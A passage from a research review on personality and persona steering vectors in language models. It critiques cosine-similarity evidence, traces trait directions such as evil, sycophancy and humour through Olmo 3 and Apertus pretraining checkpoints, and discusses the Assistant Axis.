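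The overlap also makes the vectors interfere with each other when all five traits are combined in one model. The average correlation between intended strength and measured score fell to about 0.58. Randomly setting half of each vector's entries to zero and doubling the rest reduced the interference and raised the correlation to 0.65. A prompt listing five adjectives for each trait reached 0.83.

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues added the English-trained vectors to a Korean and a Chinese model that other developers had built from the same Llama model:

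| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, no vector | 4.46 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 3.89 | 2.58 |
| Korean, high vector | 4.60 | 3.38 | 4.44 | 4.33 | 3.13 |
| Korean, low vector | 3.10 | 2.38 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 2.25 |
| Chinese, no vector | 3.32 | 3.20 | 2.25 | 3.11 | 1.43 |
| Chinese, high vector | 4.90 | 4.67 | 3.75 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
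| Chinese, low vector | 3.20 | 2.11 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.00 |

Eighteen of the 20 scores moved in the intended direction. In the other two cases, the high-conscientiousness vector lowered the conscientiousness score in Korean, and the low-neuroticism vector raised the neuroticism score in Chinese. The researchers combined 0.6 times the Korean model's own weight changes with 1.4 times the personality vector, so some of the movement in the Korean scores could come from weakening the Korean training.

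The vectors also worked on a model trained to role-play as Beethoven, whose extraversion score rose from 2.4 to 3.9, and on a model that describes photographs. These results make it unlikely that the vectors only insert particular English phrases. But all of these models derive from the same earlier model, so the results don't show whether the vectors select existing trait representations or create new ones.

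### The three comparisons

For the similarity analysis, Sun and colleagues gave inputs to two models, recorded the hidden states at each layer and computed the cosine between them. They made three comparisons:

- On questionnaire items, without a personality prompt, the similarity between the starting model and the fine-tuned models fell steadily with depth, and by larger and more varied amounts after layer 16 of 32.
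- On the same items, but with the starting model prompted to adopt the personality, similarity to the fine-tuned model stayed above 0.90 at every layer.
- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model and the fine-tuned models showed "no significant differences".

It is unclear from the paper whether the fine-tuned model also received the personality prompt in the comparison that used one. If it did, both models received identical text containing an explicit instruction, such as to act extraverted, and two closely related models would probably have similar states regardless of what the fine-tuning had done. If only the starting model received the prompt, the two inputs had different words and probably different lengths, so the result depends on which tokens the researchers compared or averaged over, which they don't report. The analysis also covers only Llama, although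 they repeated the scaling and five-trait experiments on a Qwen model.

### From similar states to existing traits

From these comparisons, Sun and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "already possess latent representations of the Big Five personality dimensions" and that the vectors highlight them. They don't set out the steps in between, but the conclusion needs something like the following premises:

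1. The similarity above 0.90 comes from the trait and not from other things the two models' states have in common.
2. When a prompt and fine-tuning lead to similar states, they do so through the same internal representation.
3. The representation existed before fine-tuning, and the prompt did not supply it.
4. The model relies on this representation when it expresses the trait.
5. Pretraining produced it.

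Showing that the similarity comes from the trait requires a comparison with a different trait. Suppose the model fine-tuned on extraverted dialogue has a similarity of 0.93 to the starting model prompted to be extraverted. If the similarity is also 0.93 when the starting model is prompted to be introverted or anxious, it comes from something all these conditions share. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports such a comparison.

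The personality prompts and the fine-tuning on human-style dialogue may make the hidden states more similar mainly by making the model talk like a person, whatever that person's personality. The prompts in the appendix ask the model to imagine being a certain kind of person "rather than a language model". Fine-tuning seems to have a similar effect, judging by the disclaimers that appeared when the researchers subtracted the vectors.

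Nor does the fall in similarity with depth show that deeper layers "encode increasingly trait-specific features", as the paper has it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found the same pattern after training that had nothing to do with personality. He trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruct model from Google, on four tasks and compared each copy's hidden states with the original's on new examples from the same task. He also ran both sets of states through a sparse autoencoder and compared the resulting features:

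| Training task | Hidden states, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

One would expect any fine-tuning to make hidden-state similarity decline somewhat with depth, because each layer's weights change slightly and its input carries the changes from earlier layers. The decline could be called trait-specific only if it were shown to be larger than the decline after other training of the same size.

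*Steering at the Source* (2026) includes a similar control, though within single models. It compares how persona vectors and hidden states on general text change from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states showed no marked change at the layers where the persona vectors shifted most. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two patterns partly resembled each other, but the persona changes were sharper and more localised. Some layers therefore probably matter specifically for personas, but a decline in similarity would not show this without the comparison with general text.

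Chopra's results also weaken the GSM8K comparison. Even training on GSM8K itself left the raw cosine similarity on new GSM8K problems at 0.968 or higher, while the autoencoder features changed considerably. A high raw cosine is therefore weak evidence that personality training left the model's handling of mathematics unchanged. The feature scores may exaggerate the change somewhat, because the autoencoder learned only from the original model's states and sets any feature below a threshold to zero. But they show that the model can change internally even when there are "no significant differences" in raw cosine.

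Even if personality training does leave the hidden states on mathematics problems unchanged, that would show only that the vector affects some inputs and not others, as weight changes can. The trait could still be new, because fine-tuning could create a way of talking that appears only in conversation. Neutral small talk would also be a better control than mathematics problems, which differ from questions about oneself in many ways besides their relevance to personality.

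Even if the prompted model and the fine-tuned model have similar hidden states, they may not use the same representation. A model's last layers prepare its next word. If both models are about to write "Yes, I love parties", their late hidden states will tend to be similar, even if they arrived at the answer in entirely different ways, because nearly the same output weights turn those states into nearly the same prediction. Similarity in the early and middle layers would be more informative, but those states mostly reflect the question, which is the same for both models.

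The premise that the starting model represented the trait before fine-tuning is more plausible, and the paper's best support for it is the behaviour of the prompted model. The traits were promptable, in the sense used earlier: a list of five adjectives per trait controlled four of the five scores better than the merged vectors did, and openness about as well. Such a list contains little information about how extraverted or anxious people talk, so the starting model evidently already contained a good deal of information about these traits. This result doesn't show whether fine-tuning uses that information or creates a separate mechanism that produces similar behaviour.

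Cosine similarity is also weak evidence of whether a model relies on what two states have in common. Researchers often use it to judge layers, treating a layer as unimportant if its output points in nearly the same direction as its input. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares this measure with the loss in performance when the layer is removed, and finds that cosine similarity over- or underestimates a layer's importance in more than 90% of cases. For example, layer 16 of an OLMo model looks irrelevant by cosine similarity, but removing such a layer can badly disrupt the output because later layers amplify the small change it makes. Similarly, the small part in which two states differ may affect behaviour more than the large part they share.

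The starting model is an instruct model, so even if every other premise held, the representation could have come from instruction training rather than pretraining.

### How a high cosine can hide opposite traits

A short calculation shows how little a raw cosine above 0.90 may say about a trait. Let m and t be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where m stands for everything two hidden states share, such as the question and the format of the conversation, and t stands for the trait. Take the states

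a = 10m + t

b = 10m − t

The hidden states 10m + t and 10m − t, where m and t are perpendicular unit vectors, have a dot product of 100 − 1 = 99 and a squared length of 101 each, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Their trait parts, t and −t, are exact opposites, so subtracting the shared part, 10m, changes the cosine to −1.

Cosine similarity can be high even when the shared part is less than ten times as long as the trait part. Two states with opposite traits have a cosine of 0.90 when the shared part is about 4.4 times as long. If one state has the trait and the other lacks it, the shared part only needs to be about twice as long.

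Real hidden states have large shared parts. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. The average would be 0 if the states pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply until almost any two words in the last layer had a cosine close to 1. This unevenness is called anisotropy.

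Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a few individual dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If one dimension has very large values in every state, its term makes up most of the sum used to compute similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few such "rogue" dimensions accounted for most of the similarity between random words. A comparison of raw states can therefore depend almost entirely on a few of the model's thousands of dimensions, which may be unrelated to the trait.

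Anisotropy varies widely among newer models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measures it in six recent models' token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next most anisotropic model. The paper subtracts the average vector before computing any cosines, the same correction as removing 10m in the example.

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured hidden-state similarity directly. They had three instruct models play 30 characters over 15-turn conversations and recorded the hidden state just before each reply. At layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which a different team, Sun and colleagues, also used, random pairs of states had an average cosine of 0.346. The average was 0.618 in a Qwen model and 0.205 in a Mistral model.

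So anisotropy alone doesn't explain a similarity above 0.90 in this Llama model. But random pairs are too easy a baseline because they differ in character, topic and point in the conversation, whereas the similarity argument is based on comparing states on the same questionnaire items. The right baseline is the same item with a different trait.

Sun, Lu and colleagues also tested how well cosine similarity recovers which character the model is playing. They labelled each state according to its nearest neighbours by cosine, and compared this with a trained linear probe. The scores below give the chance of ranking a state from the right character above a state from another one, so 0.5 is guessing:

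| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, ten directions taken from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine, ten directions of greatest variation | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The hidden states contained much more information about the character than their raw similarity showed. Centring the states by subtracting their overall average hardly helped, changing the scores by less than 0.005. Centring removes a constant shared part that inflates every cosine, as in the example with m and t, but the states in the conversations also vary with topic and wording, and that variation remains. Restricting the comparison to directions that distinguish the characters removes most of it. Using the directions of greatest variation doesn't help, presumably because they mostly track other things.

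The gap between cosine and the probe largely disappeared when the researchers classified the sentiment of single sentences, so raw cosine isn't always misleading. It also matched behaviour in Ye and colleagues' pruning experiments, where the personality types that failed to separate had similarities above 0.97. But a high cosine similarity supports a claim about a trait only when the similarity is clearly lower for pairs with different traits.

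### A better similarity test

A more convincing version of the experiment would compare differences between hidden states. For extraversion, one would compute

d(prompt) = h(starting model, extraverted prompt) − h(starting model, introverted prompt)

d(tuned) = h(extraverted fine-tuned model) − h(introverted fine-tuned model)

and average each over many questions before taking the cosine. All the models should read the same prewritten answers, and the researchers should record the states at the same answer tokens, so that different words can't produce the difference. Subtracting the opposite trait removes the question, the format and any general shift towards talking like a person. Sun and colleagues already have the ten fine-tuned models this requires.

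Subtracting the unprompted starting model's state from both the prompted and the fine-tuned states would make the two differences look alike, because both would contain the same vector. For example, if a, b and c are mutually perpendicular states of equal length, a − c and b − c have a cosine of 0.5, although a and b have a cosine of 0. High-minus-low differences avoid this problem because they share no term.

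*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares trait directions instead of raw hidden states. Across 385 trait directions at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average pairwise cosine was 0.003. The pattern of similarities among these directions correlated with the corresponding human pattern at 0.76, and subtracting the overall average barely changed that figure. Because so little of a shared component remains in these directions, a high cosine between two of them would be informative.

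The wrong-trait control is then a table of cosines, with the five prompt differences as rows and the five fine-tuning differences as columns. If prompting and fine-tuning use the same trait representations, each cosine on the diagonal should clearly exceed the others in its row and column. The off-diagonal cosines need not be zero, because the Big Five are not fully independent in language models. If all the cosines are high, the similarity comes from something the traits share, and if all are low, fine-tuning probably works by a different mechanism from prompting.

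*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses some of this design for the reverse problem, removing a persona from a Llama model. For each of five personas, it records hidden states on 250 prompts that bring the persona out and 250 matched prompts that don't, before and after the edit, and centres all 5,000 states together. For the impolite, apathetic and evil personas, the edit moved the persona states towards the matched states, which stayed fairly still. For hallucination, both groups moved together. Measuring before-and-after similarity on the persona prompts alone couldn't have distinguished these outcomes. However, the evidence comes from two-dimensional maps of the states, which can distort distances.

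A further control is a model fine-tuned in the same way but without any particular trait. The LessWrong post *Persona Cartography* includes one alongside ten Big Five versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trained adapters, compact sets of weight changes that can be added to the model or removed, using preference optimisation and then fine-tuning on the model's own reflections. The control's training text included instructions not to vary on any of the five traits, but the control still changed the model's behaviour. When users wrongly objected to an answer, it raised the rate of needless apologies almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Without the control, one might have attributed that whole effect to agreeableness.

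Unlike Sun and colleagues' vectors, each high-trait adapter had a negative cosine with its low-trait counterpart. Reversing the sign of the high-neuroticism adapter also worked about as well as using the low-neuroticism one. This is probably because the same teacher model wrote both the preferred and the rejected responses, so they differed mainly in the trait and style was less likely to affect the weights. The adapters still had a common part, since one component separated all ten from the untouched model. Shifting the adapters along this component was meant to make them cleaner, but it removed the trait, so the shared part of a weight-difference vector can't always simply be subtracted.

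These comparisons would only establish similarity, so the test also needs an intervention. Researchers would take the extraversion direction from the prompted starting model and remove it from the extraverted fine-tuned model's hidden states while the fine-tuned model answers the interview questions. If fine-tuning works through the representation that the prompt uses, the extraversion score should fall from 4.48 towards the starting model's 2.80. Removing a random direction or another trait's direction should have much less effect, and the answers should stay coherent. If the score hardly changes, the fine-tuned model produces extraversion in some other way.

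If removing r reduces extraversion, the effect is stronger evidence in the middle layers than near the output. Near the output, r may represent only the cheerful words the model is about to write, and removing it would then reduce extraversion no matter how the fine-tuned model arrived at those words.

To learn anything about pretraining, researchers would have to repeat all this with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction training. They would fine-tune it on the same dialogues and replace the personality instructions with descriptions of a character, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did. *Persona Cartography* provides a partial test by adding its adapters to blends of the base and instruct models. The adapters still worked on a blend only 25% of the way from base to instruct. The effect weakened closer to the base model, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the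 adapters had stopped working or the models could no longer answer a multiple-choice questionnaire properly.

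## Trait directions in base models

Other researchers have looked for trait directions directly in base models, including checkpoints from before midtraining.

### Llama 2 before and after chat training

An early attempt to find trait directions in a base model is the 2023 blog post *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, which its author calls a rough write-up of one day's experiment. It compares Meta's Llama 2 7B with the chat model Meta made from it using human feedback. Both models read multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, agreeableness, power-seeking and similar behaviours, each once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't. The author then averaged the difference between the hidden states at the two answers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) steers a model with vectors built from similar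 contrasting pairs, whereas the post only compares the vectors' directions.

The cosine similarity between the base and chat models' directions was close to 1 in the first few layers, then fell. For some behaviours it rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11 of 32 before declining.

The high similarity in the first layers means little, because hidden states there still depend mostly on the tokens, which are the same for both models. The recovery is more informative. From about layer 11, each direction also changed more slowly from one layer to the next, and the author suggests that the model has extracted the abstract concept by this point. If so, chat training left the base model's version of some concepts largely intact at the layer where it forms. But the author doesn't compare directions for different behaviours, so part of the 0.9 similarity could come from something all the questions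 share, such as the answer format.

### Tracing four traits through pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait directions from base models at successive stages of pretraining and steered with them. Their main model was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used 17 checkpoints, mostly from early in training, ranging from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. The four traits they studied were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

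The researchers brought out a trait by putting a description of a character named Alex before an unfinished sentence. The evil Alex has "a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", and his counterpart has "a strong ethical compass". The model then continued a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations gave 100 combinations per trait. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those above 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Two people agreed with the judge about 91% of the time on which of two responses showed more of the trait, but this was an easy test because the judge had scored one response in each pair below 20 and the other above 70.

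Steering used the scaled formula given earlier, with a strength of 0.5 for three of the traits and 0.3 for humour. The test prompts described new situations and left out the description of Alex's character, so only the vector could introduce the trait.

Two controls tested whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. One was a random direction. The other was computed from the same filtered responses as the real vector, but with the "evil" and "harmless" labels shuffled. Both controls had effects near zero at the five checkpoints tested, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. Disturbing the model is therefore not enough to make its text seem evil to the judge.

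The controls don't show that each vector is specific to its trait. That would require scoring steered text for other traits, for example by checking whether the evil vector also makes text more impolite. Specificity is in doubt for these two traits because the evil and impolite directions changed in parallel during pretraining, and the researchers suspect that the two representations are intertwined.

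### When usable directions appear

The table shows how much the trait score, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed when the researchers steered a checkpoint with its own vector. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Tokens seen | Evil | Sycophancy | Impoliteness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | incoherent text | incoherent text | incoherent text | incoherent text |
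| 8.4 billion | trait absent | incoherent text | incoherent text | trait absent |
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | trait absent |
| 21 billion | +8.7* | +8.8* | +13.6 | +1.2* |
| 84 billion | +18.6 | +7.6* | +25.6 | +5.3 |
| 415 billion | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
| 2.97 trillion | +17.6 | +13.6 | +25.4 | +8.2 |
| 5.93 trillion | +19.0 | +30.4 | +32.0 | +8.9 |
| 6.08 trillion (finished base model) | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |

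Three of the four traits had a working vector by 12.6 billion tokens, which the researchers count as within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector was about as strong at 84 billion tokens as at the end. Humour had no consistent effect until about 3 trillion tokens. The researchers suggest that evil is common online and simple to express, while humour requires a better grasp of how people use language. They did not measure how often either appears in the training data. Humour's weaker steering strength may also explain part of its low scores, but not their increase over training.

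The checkpoint at 5.93 trillion tokens comes from just before midtraining, and its vectors already had strong effects. Assistant-style midtraining data therefore cannot have produced these directions.

The effects measured at individual checkpoints are noisy. The effect for sycophancy rose from 7.2 points at 210 billion tokens to 42.5 at 415 billion, then fell to 13.6 by 2.97 trillion. The tests at individual checkpoints are also not corrected for multiple comparisons. The contrast between evil and humour is large enough to be reliable despite these problems, but the exact order in which the other traits appeared is not reliable.

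The steered text gives some idea of what the early vectors contain. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could. With the evil vector, the model wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". With the humour vector, it wrote that the internet began with a well-known troll named Squid.

The sycophancy examples are less convincing. When someone asked Alex to assess an over-optimistic plan, the steered model wrote about his potential for achievement and a very positive outcome. The judge scored this 77 for sycophancy, although Alex doesn't tell anyone what they want to hear. The early vector may have selected a generally positive tone, which is simpler than sycophancy and probably easier to learn.

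A similar doubt applies to evil, because the prompt supplies part of the trait. The description of Alex quoted above is about 50 words long and includes "suffering", "malice" and "pain". A model trained on 12.6 billion tokens might continue it with more violent vocabulary, and the resulting vector would then represent violent subject matter more than a disposition to do harm. Either way, the model must have learned associations with the description's words, so the result still favours selection or combination over creation, but it doesn't show how closely the vector matches the trait it is named after.

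### Why the starting date is uncertain

The filter keeps only coherent text that shows the trait, so these directions had formed by 0.22% at the latest, and weaker versions may have existed earlier, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that a checkpoint's success at writing the trait on request did not predict the strength of its vector. Some checkpoints that rarely succeeded yielded vectors as strong as those from later checkpoints.

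The filter also prevents the experiment from testing the creation reading directly. After training on 8.4 billion tokens, Olmo 3 wrote coherent text but no usable evil text, even when prompted with a description of an evil character. If adding the finished model's evil vector to this checkpoint produced harmful text, that would suggest the vector can supply something the checkpoint could not produce from a prompt. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues only moved vectors from earlier checkpoints to later models.

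The findings partly replicate in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data and a different tokenizer. The researchers tested 15 checkpoints from 210 billion to 15 trillion tokens. The first is already 1.4% of the way through pretraining, so these checkpoints cannot be used to confirm how early the directions appear. At the first checkpoint, the evil vector added 10.9 points and the impolite vector added 22.9. The sycophancy vector had no significant effect until 630 billion tokens.

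Humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in Olmo 3, even though Apertus also rarely wrote humorous text on request before its final checkpoints. Humour's late and weak appearance in Olmo 3 may therefore have more to do with that model or its steering settings than with pretraining in general.

### Early vectors in the finished assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues next added vectors from each base checkpoint to the finished Olmo 3 instruct model, which answered in its usual chat format. They report that even very early vectors still steer it. The size of the effects makes this claim much weaker than it sounds:

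| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophancy | Impoliteness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8* | no vector |
| 210 billion tokens | +5.2 | +9.0 | −0.1* | +0.2 |
| 2.97 trillion tokens | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| 5.93 trillion tokens | +8.0 | +9.8 | +6.9 | +1.4 |
| Finished base model | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |
| Instruct model itself | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

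The earliest evil vector changed the score by less than 0.1 points out of 100, but the change was statistically significant, presumably because the instruct model almost never sounds evil without steering, so even a tiny increase is detectable. No evil vector from before 100 billion tokens added more than 3.4 points. For impoliteness, no vector from before about 3 trillion tokens had a significant effect.

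The exception is sycophancy, whose vector after 12.6 billion tokens of pretraining had about two-thirds of the effect of the finished base model's vector. So a sycophancy direction from very early pretraining carries over to the assistant, but we cannot say this of impoliteness.

Vectors from later in pretraining are better evidence of a link between pretraining and the assistant. The finished base model's evil vector had more than half the effect of the instruct model's own. Although the base model's vector was taken from continuations about a character called Alex, it made an assistant's replies to a user more harmful, which suggests that the base-model directions don't concern only a described character.

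Most of the loss in effect came from preference optimisation. The finished base model's evil vector added 24.0 points after supervised fine-tuning, 12.6 after preference optimisation and 11.3 after reinforcement learning. The impoliteness vector added 20.0, 10.3 and 9.6 points at the same stages. The sycophancy vector's effect fell less, from 9.8 to 7.7 and then 7.1. Preference optimisation could well make harmful or rude text harder to bring out without removing the underlying representation.

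The impoliteness results show why a failed vector is poor evidence that a trait is missing. The supervised fine-tuned model's own impolite vector added only 2.5 points, which was not significant. The researchers attribute this to the polite examples in its fine-tuning data. But the base model's vector added 20.0 points in the same fine-tuned model, so that model could still be steered toward impoliteness. The weak result came from either the vector extracted from the fine-tuned model or the steering settings, which differed between the two tests.

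In Apertus, the results varied by trait. Impolite vectors from the first eight checkpoints raised the instruct version's score by 4 to 9 points, and most of these increases were not statistically significant. Every impolite vector from 2.94 trillion tokens onwards added more than 20 points. Sycophancy vectors also worked well from 2.94 trillion tokens, but were erratic before that. Evil vectors had little effect at any stage, and the one from the finished base model added 4.5 points.

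### One lasting direction or several in succession

The earliest usable vectors in Olmo 3 had a cosine of about 0.3 with the finished base model's vector for the same trait. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of around 0.016, so the overlap is very unlikely to be chance. But only about 9% (0.3²) of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction, and the rest is perpendicular to it.

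Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe this as one direction that training gradually refines. They point out that vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were always similar, with the largest changes early on. But training could also replace one representation with another in steps small enough to keep neighbouring vectors similar. Turning a direction by 10 degrees leaves it with a cosine similarity of 0.985 to its previous position, yet nine such turns in the same plane make it perpendicular to where it began.

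Shared vocabulary could also explain the overlap of 0.3, even without a lasting trait representation. Every checkpoint received the same prompts, so the responses probably shared words such as "kill" and "hurt". If the model's encoding of those words stayed fairly stable, the vectors would overlap even if training had rebuilt all its more abstract representations.

The Apertus results suggest that the answer depends on the trait. In each row below, all three columns use the same strength, and the first two use the same vector, taken at 420 billion tokens.

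| Trait | 420-billion-token vector, same checkpoint | 420-billion-token vector, finished base model | Finished base model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +43.8 | +6.2* | +14.0 |
| Sycophancy | +9.9* | +16.2 | +26.3 |
| Impoliteness | +39.0 | +8.8* | +24.2 |

The early evil and impolite vectors lost most of their effect when moved to the finished model, partly because the finished model responded less to steering in general at these strengths, as its own vectors show. But the early vectors also had much less effect than the finished model's own vectors, so the directions that the later layers respond to had probably changed. The early sycophancy vector, by contrast, worked better in the finished model than at its own checkpoint. This agrees with the Olmo 3 results, where sycophancy was the only trait whose vector stayed close to its starting position in a two-dimensional map.

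Some of the drift may come from changes in the text used to build the vectors, since each checkpoint generated its own text and that text changed as the model improved. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a judge sort the evil responses by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, reaction to a wounded ego, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common early in the training of Olmo 3 and also increased in Apertus. A vector built from more sadistic text would point in a different direction even if the model represented each motive exactly as before.

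Giving every checkpoint the same prewritten text would remove this source of change. Researchers could then remove the early direction from the finished model's hidden states while the model writes as an evil Alex. If evil scores fell more than after removing a random direction, the finished model would still be using the early direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added directions but did not remove them, so they showed that the traits are steerable, but not whether the model uses these directions in ordinary text.

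### Alex's trait or the speaker's

A base model has no fixed speaker. It can continue a diary, a novel or a forum argument, so a trait in its text may belong to a narrator, a character or the tone of the whole passage. One steered continuation, generated after 21 billion tokens of training, began with a situation about Alex but soon switched to an unnamed narrator complaining about "a huge waste of my time". The judge counted it as impolite, although the vector had changed the tone of the text rather than Alex's manners.

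To see how much the form of the text matters, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector from two other formats. In the dialogue format, a friend asks Alex for advice and the model writes his reply. In the story format, the model reads a few example stories with malicious characters and then continues a neutral opening. They used each of the three vectors to steer the finished Olmo 3 base model in all three formats:

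| Vector taken from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7* |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Each vector worked outside its own format, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not quite significant. This transfer is good evidence that the vectors capture more than the layout or phrasing of one kind of prompt. The test format made more difference than where the vector came from, and even the story vector worked best on dialogue.

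Yet the three vectors pointed in different directions, with all cosines between them below 0.5. If each consists of a common part and a perpendicular part specific to its format, a cosine of 0.45 means that the common part makes up 45% of the squared length. Averaging the three equally would raise this to about 71%, so the average should steer better if the common part produces all of the steering effect. The researchers made a combined vector by pooling the responses, and it was not consistently better than the vector from descriptions. But this doesn't test the prediction well, because 72% of the description pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogue, so descriptions probably dominated the pool.

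The parts of each vector specific to its format might represent different kinds of evil. In Olmo 3, the description vector produced more responses about wounded egos, while the dialogue vector produced more idealistic harm and hardly any sadism. But in Apertus the dialogue vector made sadism more prominent, so these associations don't seem to be general. The judge's labels for the four motives were also checked against only 28 human labels. A simpler possibility is that several different vectors can produce the same behaviour, a general problem that *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses.

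Format also had a stronger effect in Apertus. All three vectors worked across formats, but in each format the highest score came from the vector taken from that format. On stories, for instance, the story vector scored 21.3 and the dialogue vector 5.3.

Transfer can fail more seriously when the task changes as well. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors extracted with prompts that ask for a particular style. The traits became significantly weaker when the model had to summarise a text or write an email. Descriptions, dialogues and stories about an evil character are fairly similar by comparison, so transfer between them doesn't show that a base model has a representation of evil that works in any kind of text.

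### The Assistant Axis

Alex is always someone other than the model, but later training gives the model its own character to speak as, the default assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates this assistant from other characters and asked whether base models already have it.

Lu and colleagues began with three instruct models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and leviathan, each model answered 240 questions under five prompts. A judge separated the answers that fully adopted the role from those in which the model still presented itself as an AI, and the researchers averaged the hidden states over the first group to get the role's vector. They then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one and applied principal component analysis, which finds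 the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, lay almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means:

v = mean(h, default assistant) − mean(h, fully adopted roles)

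At the middle layer, its cosine with the main direction of variation was above 0.71 in every model.

To compare a pretrained model with its instruct version, one study gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the instruct version had written, and recorded its hidden states. The base and instruct vectors for the same role had cosines above 0.99. Part of that similarity comes from what all the answers have in common, because each role vector is an average hidden state. The main directions of variation are a better measure of similarity, since the analysis subtracts the common part before finding them. The top three had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two models.

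Base Gemma distinguishes an assistant's text from a bard's along much the same directions as the instruct model. Both models were given the same answers, though, and the assistant's answers differ from the bard's in vocabulary and style as well as character. The result shows that the distinction can be read from base Gemma's activations, but not that the model would use the same directions when generating text.

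Lu and colleagues addressed part of this gap with a steering experiment. They added the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the hidden states of the matching base models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times at each steering strength. A judge model then sorted the completions by occupation or trait.

Steering towards the assistant end made both models write more often as therapists, consultants and other people in supportive jobs. Religious and spiritual purposes became much less common. Descriptions such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful" became more common. Gemma also mentioned fewer extraverted and neurotic traits, while Llama mentioned fewer traits related to openness.

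Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly draws on helpful human characters already present in base models, and that later training adds further associations, such as being an AI. This fits the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training selects one. The judge's categories had no separate label for AI systems, which makes the claim about later training harder to check. But the researchers chose the labels after summarising the completions, so they would probably have added one for AI systems if claims to be an AI had been frequent.

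The experiment shows that the base models' later layers, which had received no assistant training, turned the vector into related human qualities. It doesn't show that the base models had the axis as a single direction, because the axis came from the instruct models. If instruction training had created the axis from nothing, there would be little reason to expect therapists and friendliness in the completions. A random direction of the same length would be a useful control, since steering in any direction might make some unusual completions rarer.

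Fixed vectors derived from training can also improve base models. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) fine-tuned three base models, then replaced the input-dependent effect of each weight change with a constant vector. This kept 85% of the gain from fine-tuning.

Combination seems to fit the Assistant Axis best of the accounts compared earlier. In both base models, the vector brought together agreeableness, professional roles and a lack of spirituality, but its other effects differed between the models. A single "assistant" trait already present in the base models would more likely have produced the same profile in each. However, this evidence concerns how the simulated speakers describe themselves. Researchers could test whether the speakers would also behave more helpfully by steering the base models as they write replies to someone asking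 for help in a dialogue.

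## Whether fine-tuning reuses what pretraining left

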